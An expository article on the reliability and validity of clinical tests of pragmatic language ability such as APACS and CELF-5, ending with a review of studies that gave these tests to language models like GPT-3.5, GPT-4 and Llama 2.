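Clinicians also want to know whether a patient has improved after therapy. A gain of a point and a half on Narratives could come from practice alone. Arcara and Bambini therefore published thresholds for real change. They predict the second score from the first, allowing for practice and for the tendency of unusually low scores to be followed by more ordinary ones. The clinician counts a change as real only if the second score is far from this prediction.

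A different set of questions would avoid the practice effect, but it makes one person's scores harder to compare. Bischetti, Frau and colleagues (2025), in *Development and Validation of a Rapid Tool to Measure Pragmatic Abilities*, introduced APACS Brief, a ten-minute version with new items, and tested it on 287 healthy adults. It comes in two forms. The 79 people who took both had almost identical averages, 0.83 and 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the forms are equally hard. But the correlation between their two scores was only 0.48, which means the forms often rank the same people differently. This hardly affects comparisons between group averages, but it makes it much harder to tell whether one patient has improved.

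### Why healthy people get nearly everything right

On four of the six APACS tasks, the median score is the maximum. On Figurative Language 1, at least three quarters of the participants got all 15 items right and nobody got fewer than 13. Because most test-takers score at or near the maximum (a ceiling effect), the test cannot rank them.

This would be a flaw in an exam, but Arcara and Bambini say that APACS is suited to detecting impairments, not to measuring the proficiency of healthy people. A test for colour blindness works the same way. Nearly everyone with normal vision reads all the numbers in the dots, so a perfect score doesn't show exceptional colour vision. Because healthy people make so few mistakes on APACS, a patient who makes five on Figurative Language 1 stands out. But scoring 15 instead of 14 doesn't show that a person understands idioms better, since the person with 14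 may have misheard a sentence.

A pragmatic test can produce a wide range of scores among healthy people. On Wilson and Bishop's cartoon test of implicature, which has items like the one about the police and the trains, 117 adults scored between 8 and 36 out of 36, with an average of 28.9. But the right answers on such a test are less certain. On a quarter of the items, about a third or more of the adults chose an answer other than the one in the key, and when so many competent speakers disagree with the key, it is unclear whether they or the key are wrong.

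Wilson and Bishop defend these harder items statistically. People who chose the keyed answer also tended to do well on the rest of the test, which suggests that they were better at something and had not merely guessed the researchers' opinion. Wilson and Bishop dropped the one item that failed this check. The defence is reasonable, but it only shows that the items agree with each other. Two groups with different habits of conversation could produce the same pattern if one consistently chose the keyed answer and the other consistently chose something else.

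### Do people with communication difficulties score lower?

A reliable test measures something consistently, but not necessarily the ability it is meant to measure. That ability is called the construct, and construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of it. Nobody can observe pragmatic competence directly, so the evidence has to be indirect.

Expert opinion is the easiest kind of evidence to collect. Arcara and Bambini asked four linguists and a psycholinguist to rate, from 1 to 5, how well each part of APACS measures what it is meant to measure. The average ratings ranged from 4.4 to 5. This rules out obvious blunders, but experts judge only how an item looks, and people may answer it in a way the experts did not think of.

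A better check is whether people already known to have pragmatic difficulties score lower on the test than others. Psychologists call this known-groups evidence. An early comparison of 39 patients with schizophrenia and 32 healthy people found that the patients scored below the healthy group's 5th percentile on all six APACS tasks. On APACS Brief, 56 patients with schizophrenia averaged 0.58, against 0.84 for the healthy sample as a whole. A randomly chosen patient would score lower than a randomly chosen healthy person about 94 percent of the time.

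How useful the test is depends on who takes it. At the cut-off that best separated the two groups, APACS Brief correctly identified 80 percent of the patients and wrongly flagged 7 percent of the healthy people. If a psychiatric clinic gives it to 1,000 people, half of whom have schizophrenia, about 436 will score below the cut-off, and 402 of them will have the illness. If a town gives it to 1,000 residents, ten of whom have schizophrenia, about 76 will score below the cut-off, and only eight of them will have the illness. Bischetti and colleagues sensibly recommend the short test for people already at risk, for example after a severe head injury.

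A person can also have a diagnosis without a pragmatic impairment. Of the 56 patients, 11 scored above the normative cut-offs on both APACS and APACS Brief, so their conversation and understanding of figurative language were within the normal range. Another 15, more than a quarter of the patients, scored below the cut-off on one test and above it on the other, even though the two tests come from the same research group and share most of their tasks.

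More recent evidence shows how much the result depends on the items. Bischetti, Bambini and colleagues (2026), in *The Physical and Mental Metaphors (PMM) task and its validation in schizophrenia*, asked 143 patients and 57 healthy people to explain 14 metaphors. Half were about physical traits or behaviour, such as "Some singers are nightingales", and half about mental traits, such as "Some friends are anchors". The patients averaged 17.7 out of 28 and the healthy people 22.3, a clear difference, but the groups overlapped a great deal. A random patient would score lower than a random healthy person about 74 percent of the time, and the best cut-off correctly classified only 55 percent of the patients and misclassified 19 percent of the healthy people.

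The metaphors about physical traits separated the groups much better than those about mental traits did (81 percent against 60). Healthy people also found the mental-trait metaphors harder, so a poor answer to one was weaker evidence of a problem. The most useful items for detecting impairment are those that healthy people find easy.

A weakness of known-groups evidence is that patients differ from healthy people in many ways at once. Schizophrenia can affect attention, memory and motivation, and any of these could lower a score on a test of metaphors. In the metaphor study, the patients scored only slightly lower on a battery of general cognitive tests than the 34 healthy people who took it, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Among the patients, metaphor scores correlated only weakly with general cognition (0.34). General cognitive decline therefore probably doesn't explain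 the whole gap in metaphor scores, although tiredness, medication or lack of interest might explain some of it.

The broadest comparison, *Ten years of using the APACS test* (Frau, Bosia and colleagues, 2025), combined several studies with a total of 454 participants. All seven clinical groups did worse than healthy people at understanding: people with schizophrenia, Parkinson's disease, right-hemisphere stroke, traumatic brain injury, multiple sclerosis, dyslexia, and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease of the nerve cells that control movement. The patients with schizophrenia had the most severe difficulties. Only the groups with Parkinson's disease, stroke, brain injury and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis were impaired in producing language.

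Schizophrenia's absence from the second list is surprising, because the Interview, a production task, showed one of the largest gaps between patients and healthy people in the early comparison. One possible reason is that the production score averages the Interview with the Description task, on which nearly every healthy person gets full marks and many patients may too. In that case, the average would hide a real problem in conversation.

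### One ability or several?

A clinician who reports one total score assumes that the test measures one ability. If skill at explaining proverbs has little to do with skill at taking hints, the total averages unrelated skills, and a low total could mean several different problems.

Researchers usually investigate this with factor analysis. If people who do well on one task also tend to do well on another, the two tasks may depend on the same ability. Factor analysis extends this reasoning to many tasks at once, looking for a small number of underlying abilities, or factors, that would produce the correlations between them. A task's loading on a factor is roughly its correlation with that factor.

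Arcara and Bambini found two factors in APACS, after leaving out the Description task because almost everyone scored near the maximum. Figurative Language 2 had the highest loading on the first factor (0.96), and Narratives, Figurative Language 1 and Interview had lower loadings (0.43 to 0.48). The second factor consisted mainly of Humor (0.97) and Narratives (0.50). Arcara and Bambini suggest that figurative language depends more on executive function, because a person has to suppress the literal reading, and that humor depends more on theory of mind. They present this as one possible interpretation and call for independent evidence.

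The two-factor result is weaker than it looks. Each factor nearly coincides with a single task, so the analysis shows little more than that explaining proverbs and choosing punchlines are different activities. Two factors are also a lot for five scores, and a model that flexible will fit almost any data. Petit, Mengarelli and colleagues (2025) found only one factor when they gave a French version of APACS to 184 people aged 14 to 88 in *When do pragmatic abilities peak?*

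A much larger study used many more tasks. Floyd, Jouravlev and colleagues (2025), in *Three distinct components of pragmatic language use*, analysed data from 776 people, each of whom completed about eight hours of tasks online. The tasks included jokes, sarcasm and indirect requests. They sorted into three groups:

- **Social conventions.** People who did well with indirect requests also tended to do well with irony.
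- **Intonation.** MIT News' *When it comes to language, context matters* gives the example "I wanted blue and black socks." A speaker who stresses "black" implies that someone forgot the black ones.
- **Causal reasoning from knowledge of the world.** Wilson and Bishop's item about the police looks like an example, since the hearer has to know that passing trains are noisy and that noise drowns out speech.

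*A tripartite structure of pragmatic language abilities*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that the three groups appeared in a first sample of 376 people, after controlling for IQ, and largely appeared again in a second sample of 400. The researchers also used the second sample to check that the intonation tasks did not group together merely because they involved listening. The replication makes this the strongest evidence so far that pragmatic competence has parts. However, the researchers decided what each group had in common only after seeing which tasks were in it, so another reader might choose a different label from "social conventions". People who will sit through eight hours of online tests may also not be typical.

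If the three components are real, most clinical batteries cover them unevenly. APACS leaves out indirect requests, irony and the meaning of a speaker's tone of voice. A patient who could no longer hear the difference between a sincere "Great" and a sarcastic one might get a perfect total on APACS. ABaCo, which includes clips in an invented language, would probably reveal the problem.

Wilson and Bishop wrote their implicature test to separate pragmatic competence from ordinary language skill, and among adults it did. Vocabulary and grammar scores together explained only about 9 percent of the variation in implicature scores. Unreliable tests can hide a strong relationship, but these were reliable enough (0.76 to 0.80) to show one if there had been one. Adding four more tests, including one on awkward conversations and one on cartoon triangles that seem to have intentions, raised the explained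 variation to 22 percent, which still leaves most of the differences between adults on the implicature test unexplained.

The link between pragmatic scores and vocabulary also seems to depend on the kind of task. In the APACS Brief study, total scores correlated with vocabulary at 0.45, while implicature scores in Wilson and Bishop's adult sample correlated with vocabulary at 0.20. One likely reason is that people taking APACS Brief have to explain expressions in their own words, which is easier with a large vocabulary, while Wilson and Bishop's participants only had to press a key.

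Pragmatic and core language skills seem more closely related in children than in adults. Wilson and Bishop (2021) tested 390 children aged 7 to 13 in *A novel online assessment of pragmatic and core language skills*. Year group, vocabulary and grammar together explained only 12 percent of the variation in implicature scores, much as in adults. But in a factor analysis, the correlation between what four pragmatic tests had in common and what the vocabulary and grammar tests had in common was 0.79, compared with 0.55 in adults. Differences in general reasoning ability explained very little of this correlation.

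Both findings can be true. A child's score on any one pragmatic test depends partly on skills that only that test requires, such as judging whether a speaker wants a long chat. These skills differ from test to test, so the factor leaves them out. Most of what the pragmatic tests share, they also share with vocabulary and grammar tests. A plot of the 390 children also showed no clear case of a child with strong vocabulary and grammar but weak pragmatics, or the reverse. Such children may still exist, since Wilson and Bishop had excluded the four children with an autism diagnosis and the rest were typical schoolchildren. Wilson and Bishop conclude that pragmatics may be better described as a family of skills than as a single domain, and that clinicians need to assess the skills separately.

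Pragmatic tests might also be measuring theory of mind, since on Grice's account a hearer has to reason about the speaker's beliefs and intentions. One might therefore expect a close link, but in the study of 454 people, Frau and colleagues found only a moderate association between theory of mind and understanding language, and none with producing it. They conclude that a pragmatic impairment is not simply a deficit in social cognition.

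That seems right, but such a correlation depends heavily on which theory-of-mind test is used. Wilson and Bishop's tests of awkward conversations and of cartoon triangles both require people to work out what someone thinks or feels, but the correlation between them was only 0.10. We therefore can't tell from a moderate correlation between one such test and APACS how much people use theory of mind when they interpret a hint.

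### Whose conventions?

The APACS norms come from Italians, and the test uses Italian proverbs. A translated version needs new cut-offs, because an expression that everyone knows in one language may be obscure in another. The French version needed its own sample, in which Petit and colleagues found that scores rose until about age 25 to 30 and that performance on some tasks declined after 70. People of higher socioeconomic status did better on most tasks. A clinician who judged a 16-year-old from a poor family by the scores of middle-aged professionals could mistake normal performance for impairment.

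Examiners can adjust for language and age fairly easily because those differences are obvious, but habits of conversation are harder to adjust for. Jouravlev, a native speaker of Russian, told MIT News that Russians are more direct and might therefore process indirect requests differently from English speakers. If so, a Russian immigrant who takes "It's cold in here" as a remark about the temperature may be following the conventions she grew up with, and she would lose points for it on a test with English norms. The Greek researchers who rewrote the Montreal stories were trying to avoid this problem, but rewriting only helps when the examiner knows which conventions the test-taker has learned, and many people use more than one set.

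The order in which children learn about other minds also differs between cultures. *Pragmatics and Theory of Mind across cultures* (2025) reports that in some places children first understand that people can hold different beliefs, while in others they first understand that people can lack knowledge. A checklist that treats one of these orders as normal would make some typically developing children look delayed.

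According to one explanation discussed in *Pragmatics and Theory of Mind across cultures*, children learn about minds through everyday routines and conversation, which differ from place to place.

Some autism researchers question whether a low score shows a deficit at all. Marocchini (2023), in *Impairment or difference?*, points out that research on non-autistic people increasingly treats pragmatic competence as something that varies between individuals and that speakers negotiate with each other. If that is right for non-autistic people, it is hard to see why a different communication style should count as an impairment only when the speaker is autistic.

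In the item about Nina and her empty glass, Nina expects Tom to take the hint. If Tom is autistic and prefers people to ask for what they want, the conversation fails because the two of them have different expectations. Under the scoring rules, the whole failure counts against Tom. In a family where everyone asked directly, his literal answer would be normal and Nina's hint would be unusual.

This objection is strongest for lifelong differences. A man who understood his wife's hints before his stroke and now misses them has lost an ability. Clinicians rarely have a score from before the stroke, so they use the norms to estimate what he could probably do then. An autistic adult hasn't lost an earlier ability, so the norms only show how far she is from the majority.

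Being far from the majority can still make life difficult. Bischetti and colleagues cite research linking pragmatic difficulties in schizophrenia to problems in daily life, especially in relationships. A person who misses hints at work may need help whether or not anyone calls it an impairment, but that help need not be therapy. A speech-language pathologist might practise hints with the man who had the stroke, while for the autistic adult it may work better to ask her colleagues to say directly what they want.

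## What happened when language models took clinical tests?

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within about two months researchers in Italy were giving it the tests that neuropsychologists use on patients. Other groups followed with tests of hints, sarcasm and tactless remarks. The models in these studies date from 2022 to 2024 and include GPT-3.5, which ran ChatGPT at its launch, OpenAI's later GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and rivals such as Meta's Llama 2. Newer models have long since replaced them, so the scores are poor evidence of what a chatbot can do in December 2026. The changes to the tests are still relevant. Examiners had to drop pictures, reword questions and suspend scoring rules before a program could take some of the tests at all, and in one study changing a rule affected the score more than changing the model did.

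### Models against the norms

Barattieri Di San Pietro, Frau and colleagues (2023), in *The Pragmatic Profile of ChatGPT*, gave APACS to ChatGPT when it ran on GPT-3.5 and compared its results with human performance. ChatGPT's results were mostly human-like, but it was weaker on Grice's maxim of quantity, inferences from a text, physical metaphors and humour.

A model can look weak at humour on APACS by missing only three of the seven jokes, because nobody in the Italian norms missed more than two. ChatGPT's trouble with physical metaphors is more surprising. Healthy people in the later schizophrenia study found metaphors of this kind ("Some singers are nightingales") easier than those about mental traits, so if the items were comparable, ChatGPT had difficulty with the kind people find easier. One guess is that people have heard birdsong and a language model has only processed descriptions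 of it, but a model could also miss a handful of items for more ordinary reasons.

Barattieri Di San Pietro and colleagues conclude that a program can learn at least part of pragmatic competence from how words occur together in text. They think GPT-3.5 still lacked the parts that depend on being in a situation or on reasoning about what someone else thinks.

In ChatGPT's first weeks, the Italian study *Challenging large language models' "intelligence" with human tools* (Loconte, Orrù and colleagues, 2024) gave GPT-3.5 a set of tests of frontal lobe function. Several of the tests have published norms and cut-offs, and some concern pragmatics or theory of mind. The model received the items one at a time, in Italian, with the instructions given to patients. The researchers later repeated the procedure with GPT-4, Llama 2 and Claude 2, a 2023 model from Anthropic.

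| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 2 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining 20 common metaphors | Normal (35 of 40 points) | Normal | Normal | Low normal |
| Explaining 20 idioms | Normal (36 of 40 points) | Normal | Normal | Impaired |
| Explaining why story characters act as they do | Impaired (9 of 13, cut-off 12) | Normal | Normal | Mildly impaired |
| Spotting what is absurd in a sentence | Impaired (6 of 14) | Normal | Impaired | Impaired |

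GPT-3.5 explained metaphors and idioms better than the median person with more than 17 years of education. This seems to conflict with the APACS result, but the metaphors here were conventional and the examiners scored the explanations against standard dictionaries. That favors a model trained on dictionaries and many uses of each phrase. Llama 2 failed with idioms because only 0.11 percent of its training text was Italian. It sometimes answered in a mixture of languages, with invented words such as "apologizzare".

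GPT-3.5 scored 6 out of 14 on absurd sentences such as "Outside the farm there was a bright sunshine, while inside it was raining." The researchers wondered whether they had explained the task badly, so they tried again with an example worked through step by step, and the score fell to 2.

The norms for these tests depend on age and education, and a language model has neither. Loconte and colleagues applied the harshest correction available, which for the reasoning test meant treating every model as a person aged 31 to 45 with more than 15 years of schooling. Under that correction, GPT-3.5's score of 6 out of 14 is below the 5th percentile. The same score is within the normal range for a person aged 61 to 75 with three to seven years of schooling. The harsh correction is sensible if the aim is to avoid overstating the model's ability, but it means that the label "impaired" in the table partly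 reflects the choice of comparison group.

GPT-4 scored in the normal range on every test in the study except one, a planning puzzle about moving coloured beads between pegs. All four models did worse on that puzzle than almost any healthy person. The examiners had to describe the beads to the models in words, whereas people look at pictures and move real beads. Most failures came from moves that broke the rules, and Loconte and colleagues argue that the models had no system for monitoring their own moves.

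### A test with rules made for children

In *HumBEL*, Sicilia, Gates and Alikhani (2024) had a licensed speech-language pathologist give five parts of CELF-5, a test meant for people aged 5 to 21, to InstructGPT, a GPT-3.5 model from before ChatGPT. The pathologist also gave three of those parts to the March 2023 ChatGPT model. The five parts cover word associations, making up sentences, repeating sentences, answering questions about a story and, in the Pragmatics Profile, social use of language. The researchers removed the pictures from the word-association part, Word Classes, because the models could process only text.

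Word Classes doesn't test pragmatics, but what happened when models took it matters for any clinical test given to a model. The examiner presents three or four words, and the test-taker picks the two that go together best. With "car", "water", "stroller" and "boat", the answer is "water" and "boat". InstructGPT chose "car" and "boat", since both are transport. The 40 items get progressively harder. Under the official rules, the examiner stops after four wrong answers in a row and gives no credit for the remaining items. This spares a six-year-old twenty minutes of failure and barely affects accuracy, because a child who misses four items in a row would rarely succeed on the harder ones.

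The clinician scored the test with and without the stopping rule. She also tried three wordings of the questions for InstructGPT. A score's age equivalent is the age at which that score is typical.

| Model and wording | Score with the stopping rule | Age equivalent | Score on all items | Age equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, official wording | 3% | 3 years 2 months | 50% | 7 years 5 months |
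| InstructGPT, with labels for instruction and student | 28% | 5 years 3 months | 50% | 7 years 5 months |
| InstructGPT, as a sentence to complete | 35% | 5 years 11 months | 60% | 8 years 10 months |
| ChatGPT | 83% | 14 years 7 months | 83% | 14 years 7 months |

In the first row, the model scored 3% on 40 items, which is one right answer. The test stops after four errors in a row, so a model with one right answer can get no further than the eighth item (three errors, the right answer, then four more errors). When the clinician continued to the end with the same wording, the model got 20 items right, 19 of them after the point where the official test had ended. This raised its score from a toddler's level to a second-grader's.

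The reason is that the items were not in order of difficulty for InstructGPT. It missed easy pairs such as "shirt" and "jacket" but got hard ones such as "copious" and "teem" right. Sicilia and colleagues confirmed the pattern on roughly 10,000 new items of the same kind, which they built from a database of word associations and graded by the age at which people usually know the words. InstructGPT's accuracy hardly depended on difficulty. It was right on 49 percent of the pairs that people know by age 7, 42 percent of those they know by 15 and 45 percent of those they know by 19.

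A test-taker with an even chance on every item, easy or hard, has about a 75 percent chance of making four errors in a row somewhere among 40 items. The stopping rule ends the test at that point, so the score depends mainly on where the run happens to fall. That would explain why adding a few labels to the prompt raised InstructGPT's score from 3 percent to 28 percent under the official rule, while its score on all items stayed at 50 percent.

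Neither 7 years 5 months nor 3 years 2 months is InstructGPT's age in the sense that a clinician would mean. The higher figure is also flawed, because it comes from running every item, while the norms come from children whose examiners stopped the test early. A child who scored 50 percent had no chance to pick up points on later items, where a test-taker who guesses among four words will be right one time in six. The higher figure therefore includes credit that no child in the norms could earn.

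Near the top of a scale, a small difference in score can also mean a large difference in age equivalent. On the task of making up a sentence from given words, InstructGPT scored 94, 90 and 85 percent with the three wordings. The corresponding ages were over 21 for the first, 15 years 1 month for the second and 12 years 7 months for the third. Sicilia and colleagues warn against reading their results as a model's intellectual age, and suggest that future work use percentile ranks among people of the same age.

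### Rating the conversation of a program

The clinician had no parent or teacher to ask, so she filled in the Pragmatics Profile from what she had seen during the other tasks and in conversations held for the purpose. Some entries could not apply, because a text-only model can't make eye contact or use gestures, and a program that replies only when someone writes to it doesn't start conversations. She therefore scored the profile both with and without these entries.

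| Model | All entries | Without non-verbal and initiating behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 39% | 48% |
| ChatGPT | 45% | 60% |

On the full profile, ChatGPT and InstructGPT both scored below the level of a typical three-year-old. A shortened version leaves out the entries that a text program can't satisfy, which raised ChatGPT's score by 15 points, more than twice its lead over InstructGPT on the full profile. The shortened version has no age equivalents because nobody has normed it on children, but Sicilia and colleagues judged that InstructGPT's score on it was still far from normal at any age.

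The clinician's notes are more informative than the totals. InstructGPT said things that made no sense in context, misunderstood instructions, and gave more information than the question called for, which breaks the same maxim that ChatGPT broke on APACS. ChatGPT avoided giving opinions even when she asked for them. That might suggest anxiety or a loss of initiative in a person, but in ChatGPT the likely cause is training, since companies teach their chatbots to be careful about taking sides. Sicilia and colleagues attribute part of the low score to these safety features. One clinician made all the ratings, and nobody checked whether a second would have agreed. The CELF-5 figures for agreement between examiners are for rating people, not language models.

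### How much can five questions show?

Researchers in Japan led by Adachi developed a screening test to distinguish children with Asperger syndrome from children with similar difficulties, such as attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. It has five questions about metaphors and five about sarcasm. Yakura (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability Using a Psychiatric Screening Tool*, gave the unchanged questions to six models and compared their scores with published scores for 199 children aged 8 to 10.

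| Test-taker | Metaphors (of 5) | Sarcasm (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Dolly 2.0, 12 billion parameters | 1 | 1 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 1 | 1 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 2 | 0 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-4 | 4 | 1 |
| Children aged 8 to 10, average | 4.1 | 3.3 |

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and a model with more of them is usually more capable. In one sarcasm item, an old lady walks into an old man's overgrown garden and remarks on how beautiful it is. The test-taker has to say what she thinks of the garden. No model chose "messy", and both GPT models chose "lovely". Metaphor scores rose with model size, but sarcasm scores did not. Yakura notes that GPT-4's single point is below the average of 1.8 for 66 children with Asperger syndrome, and suggests that training on ordinary text builds linguistic intelligence but not emotional intelligence.

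Five questions are weak evidence for that. If the five sarcasm items are treated as a sample from a large pool of similar items, one correct answer suggests that GPT-4 would get 20 percent of the pool right. But the 95 percent confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with that result, runs from about 4 to 62 percent. This uses Wilson's method, which suits small samples. GPT-4's real level could therefore be anything from 0.2 to 3.1 items out of five, and the top of that range is just short of the children's 3.3. The same calculation for its four correct metaphors out of five gives 38 to 96 percent, so the two ranges overlap widely. If GPT-4 had a 50 percent chance of getting each sarcasm and metaphor item right, its two scores would still differ by three or more items about 11 percent of the time.

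Together, the six models got 15 of 30 metaphor answers and 5 of 30 sarcasm answers right, which is more convincing. But they all answered the same ten questions, and if the sarcasm questions were awkward in some way unrelated to sarcasm, every model would have scored lower on them. Yakura's results can't rule this out.

Another group had tested GPT-4 on irony with more items and many more repetitions, and got the opposite result.

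### Hints, irony and tactless remarks

In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) used the Strange Stories, the Hinting Task, and tests of irony and faux pas (remarks that accidentally hurt or embarrass someone). In the Strange Stories, the test-taker explains why a character says something that isn't literally true, such as a white lie or a bluff. They tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 in April 2023 and the largest Llama 2 model that autumn. Each model took each test 15 times, in a new chat each time. For comparison, about 50 paid native English speakers took each test online, typing their answers. Across all their experiments, the researchers excluded 13 participants who had failed to answer the questions or seemed to have used a language model to answer them.

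They made several changes to the clinical versions:

- They wrote extra items on the same pattern as the published ones, six for the Hinting Task, five for faux pas and four for the Strange Stories, in case the models had met the originals in training.
- In the Hinting Task they left out the second, more obvious hint that a patient gets after a wrong answer. An answer scored 1 only if it gave both what the speaker meant and what she wanted the other person to do, and otherwise 0.
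- In the faux pas test they counted only the last of four questions. Some people had refused to say that a character had done anything wrong, because he had merely forgotten something.

| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinting Task | Above people | No clear difference | Below people |
| Irony | Above people | Below people | Below people |
| Strange Stories | Above people | No clear difference | Below people |
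| Faux pas | Below people | Far below people | Above people |

GPT-4 outscored healthy adults on the Hinting Task under scoring rules stricter than the original ones. The margin deserves little weight because the task is easy for healthy people, and requiring both the meaning and the wanted action favours long answers. GPT-4 writes at length by default, whereas a person paid by the hour may type only "she wants help".

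On the Hinting Task and the Strange Stories, the new items were no harder than the published ones for either GPT model, which is some evidence that the models had not memorised the answers.

In the irony test, a character makes a remark that is sincere in one version of the story and ironic in another, and the test-taker says whether the speaker believed it. GPT-3.5 got every sincere remark right and missed some of the ironic ones. Llama 2 made mistakes on both kinds, so it was not simply taking everything literally. GPT-4 scored high, whereas Yakura recorded a score of one in five. The wording of the question may explain part of the difference. "Did she believe what she said?" alerts the test-taker that she may not have, much as the word "really" does in the Hinting Task. Yakura's question about the garden contains no such clue, and "lovely" is a tempting answer to it. Yakura's small sample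 of five items probably explains the rest.

### Why GPT-4 failed the faux pas test

In one of the faux pas stories, Jill has just moved house and put up new curtains. Her friend Lisa comes round and says, "Oh, those curtains are horrible, I hope you're going to get some new ones." The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the right answer is no. GPT-4 typically replied that the story did not make this clear, though it recognised that Jill would feel hurt. The two GPT models mistakenly answered yes in only two of 349 responses.

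Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations. The model might be unable to infer what Lisa knew. It might produce several possibilities without ranking them. Or it might treat "she didn't know" as the most likely explanation but not commit to it, because its training discourages claims that go beyond the evidence.

To find out, they reworded the question and asked whether it was *more likely* that the speaker knew or didn't know. GPT-4 then answered every item correctly. GPT-3.5 also improved greatly, though it still missed the faux pas in about 9 percent of cases. This favours the third explanation, since a model that couldn't make the inference would not have gained much from the rewording.

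There was a catch, however. In every story the correct answer is that the speaker didn't know, so a program that always said so would get full marks without using the story at all. Strachan and colleagues therefore wrote six new stories with three endings each. In one, Amanda meets Michael at a school reunion. He was an awkward boy who wrote poetry, and has since become confident. She then says one of three things:

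- She hopes that the awkward boy who wrote poetry isn't coming tonight, which suggests that she hasn't recognised Michael.
- She asks where the bar is, which suggests nothing either way.
- She asks whether he still writes poetry, which shows that she knows who he is.

They gave these stories to the models and to 900 new people, each of whom saw only one. GPT-4's answers changed with the ending, as people's did. GPT-4 and people differed on the neutral version, where GPT-4 declined to choose in 42 of 90 answers (47 percent) and people declined in 28 of 303 (9 percent). A question about the bar doesn't show whether Amanda knows who Michael is, so declining to choose was arguably the better answer.

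Llama 2 had scored almost perfectly on the original test, better than people. On the new stories, it leaned towards answering that Amanda didn't know when the ending was neutral, and did so about as much when she asked Michael about his poetry. It also reported an offensive remark in every story, including the ones in which she only wants a drink. It had done well on the original test because its habitual answers happened to be the correct ones.

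Llama 2 scored above people and GPT-4 below them on the original test, but the follow-ups reversed the order of the two models. Nobody would have noticed this discrepancy from the original scores alone. The control stories serve the same purpose as the plain remarks in the Montreal battery, but the published faux pas items that Strachan and colleagues used had no such controls.

GPT-4's caution resembles ChatGPT's avoidance of opinions, which the speech-language pathologist had noted. In both cases, reluctance is scored as a failure to understand. That is fair for most patients, because people who have worked out what someone probably meant usually say so. Strachan and colleagues think the Hinting Task suited GPT-4 better because its open answers let the model speculate freely, whereas the faux pas question requires a yes or a no.

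### Rewriting the Strange Stories

Since the Strange Stories are decades old and widely published, several groups have changed them to see whether the scores hold up. *Theory of mind in language, minds, and machines* (van Dijk, 2025) reports an experiment that van Dijk and his colleagues first published in 2023. They tested eleven models on three versions of seven stories: the original, a copy with different names and objects, and a new story about the same kind of remark, such as a white lie or a double bluff. For each story, they asked a yes/no question about whether the character was telling the truth, then asked why she said what she did. They compared the models with 37 children aged 7 and 8, who typed their answers on a tablet or computer.

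Four of the models were base models, which have only learned to continue text. The other seven had gone through instruction tuning, further training that uses people's preferences to reward helpful answers to requests. The base models mostly failed, even though the researchers rephrased the questions for them as sentences to complete. The tuned models from OpenAI's GPT family did best and often outscored the children, and the tuned models as a group continued to do well when the stories changed. Van Dijk and his colleagues suggest that instruction tuning rewards cooperative communication that takes the other person and the context into account. This is close to Grice's cooperative principle. However, tuning may not explain the whole difference, because several of the tuned models were also larger than the base models or differed from them in other ways.

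Babarczy, Lukács and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Possess a Theory of Mind?*, went further by varying how much help the stories give. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and three smaller models that anyone can download (Google's Gemma 2, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Microsoft's Phi 3). The paper is from March 2026, but the newest of these models came out in 2024.

In one story, captors ask a prisoner of war whether his army's tanks are by the sea or in the mountains, and they expect him to lie. He truthfully says they are in the mountains. An explanation of his reply earns 2 points if it describes the double bluff (they won't believe him, so they will look by the sea), 1 point if it mentions only that he wants to save the tanks or mislead the enemy, and 0 if it misses the point, for instance "he was scared".

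The standard story practically gives the answer away, because the reader learns that the prisoner will certainly lie and that his captors know this. Babarczy and colleagues made a reduced version of each story by cutting repeated clues, explicit mentions of what people think, and words that mark cause and effect. They also made a distracting version by adding two facts meant to be irrelevant. Each model answered every version five times. Thirty Hungarian students with advanced English each read one version, about ten per version.

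The set also included stories about physical events and animals, to check whether a model had trouble reasoning about minds in particular or making inferences in general. Over the whole set, GPT-4o scored about as well as the students, and the other four models scored clearly lower. On the stories about minds, GPT-4o and the students both averaged at least 1.84 points out of 2. A group of new stories about invented animals lowered their overall scores, with the students averaging 1.52 and GPT-4o 1.43. In these stories the reader has to work out, for example, that a creature that climbs too high for its oxygen supply will pass out and become an easy meal for scavengers.

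The reduced stories separated the models best. Scores for the students and GPT-4o fell only slightly when the clues were removed. The three small models' scores fell significantly more than the students' did, which suggests that these models had relied on the clues. GPT-3.5's scores also fell, but not significantly more than the students'.

Distracting facts lowered the students' scores too, and no model's scores fell significantly more than theirs. The test itself may be partly responsible. One of the facts added to the prisoner's story is that he had a serious concussion. A reader could suppose that the concussed man blurted out the truth, and would lose points for an answer that is more reasonable than the scoring guide implies. The other added fact is that the tanks can move quickly, which gives him a different reason not to worry about revealing where they are.

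GPT-4o's consistency is the strongest result for any model in these clinical studies, but it doesn't show that the model equals the students. With only ten students per version, a moderate difference could easily have gone undetected. Babarczy and colleagues also counted five runs of one model as five participants, although runs of the same model are much more alike than five people are. One person scored all the answers.

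### Where current models stand

No published study appears to have given APACS, ABaCo, the Montreal battery or CELF-5 to a model that was current in 2026. Boldi and colleagues did use GPT-4o with ABaCo, but to score people's answers.

The recent work closest to clinical tests of pragmatic ability concerns aphasia. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2025), in *The Text Aphasia Battery (TAB)*, adapted a short clinical test of aphasia so that a model can take it entirely in writing. They argue that traditional tests suit models badly because the tests rely on the person taking them feeling the ordinary human pressures of conversation. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) uses a version of the same battery, in which a second model reads each longer answer and marks signs such as trouble finding a word, abandoned sentences and fluent speech with almost no content. These are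 signs of damaged language, and a model could show none of them and still fail to understand any hints.

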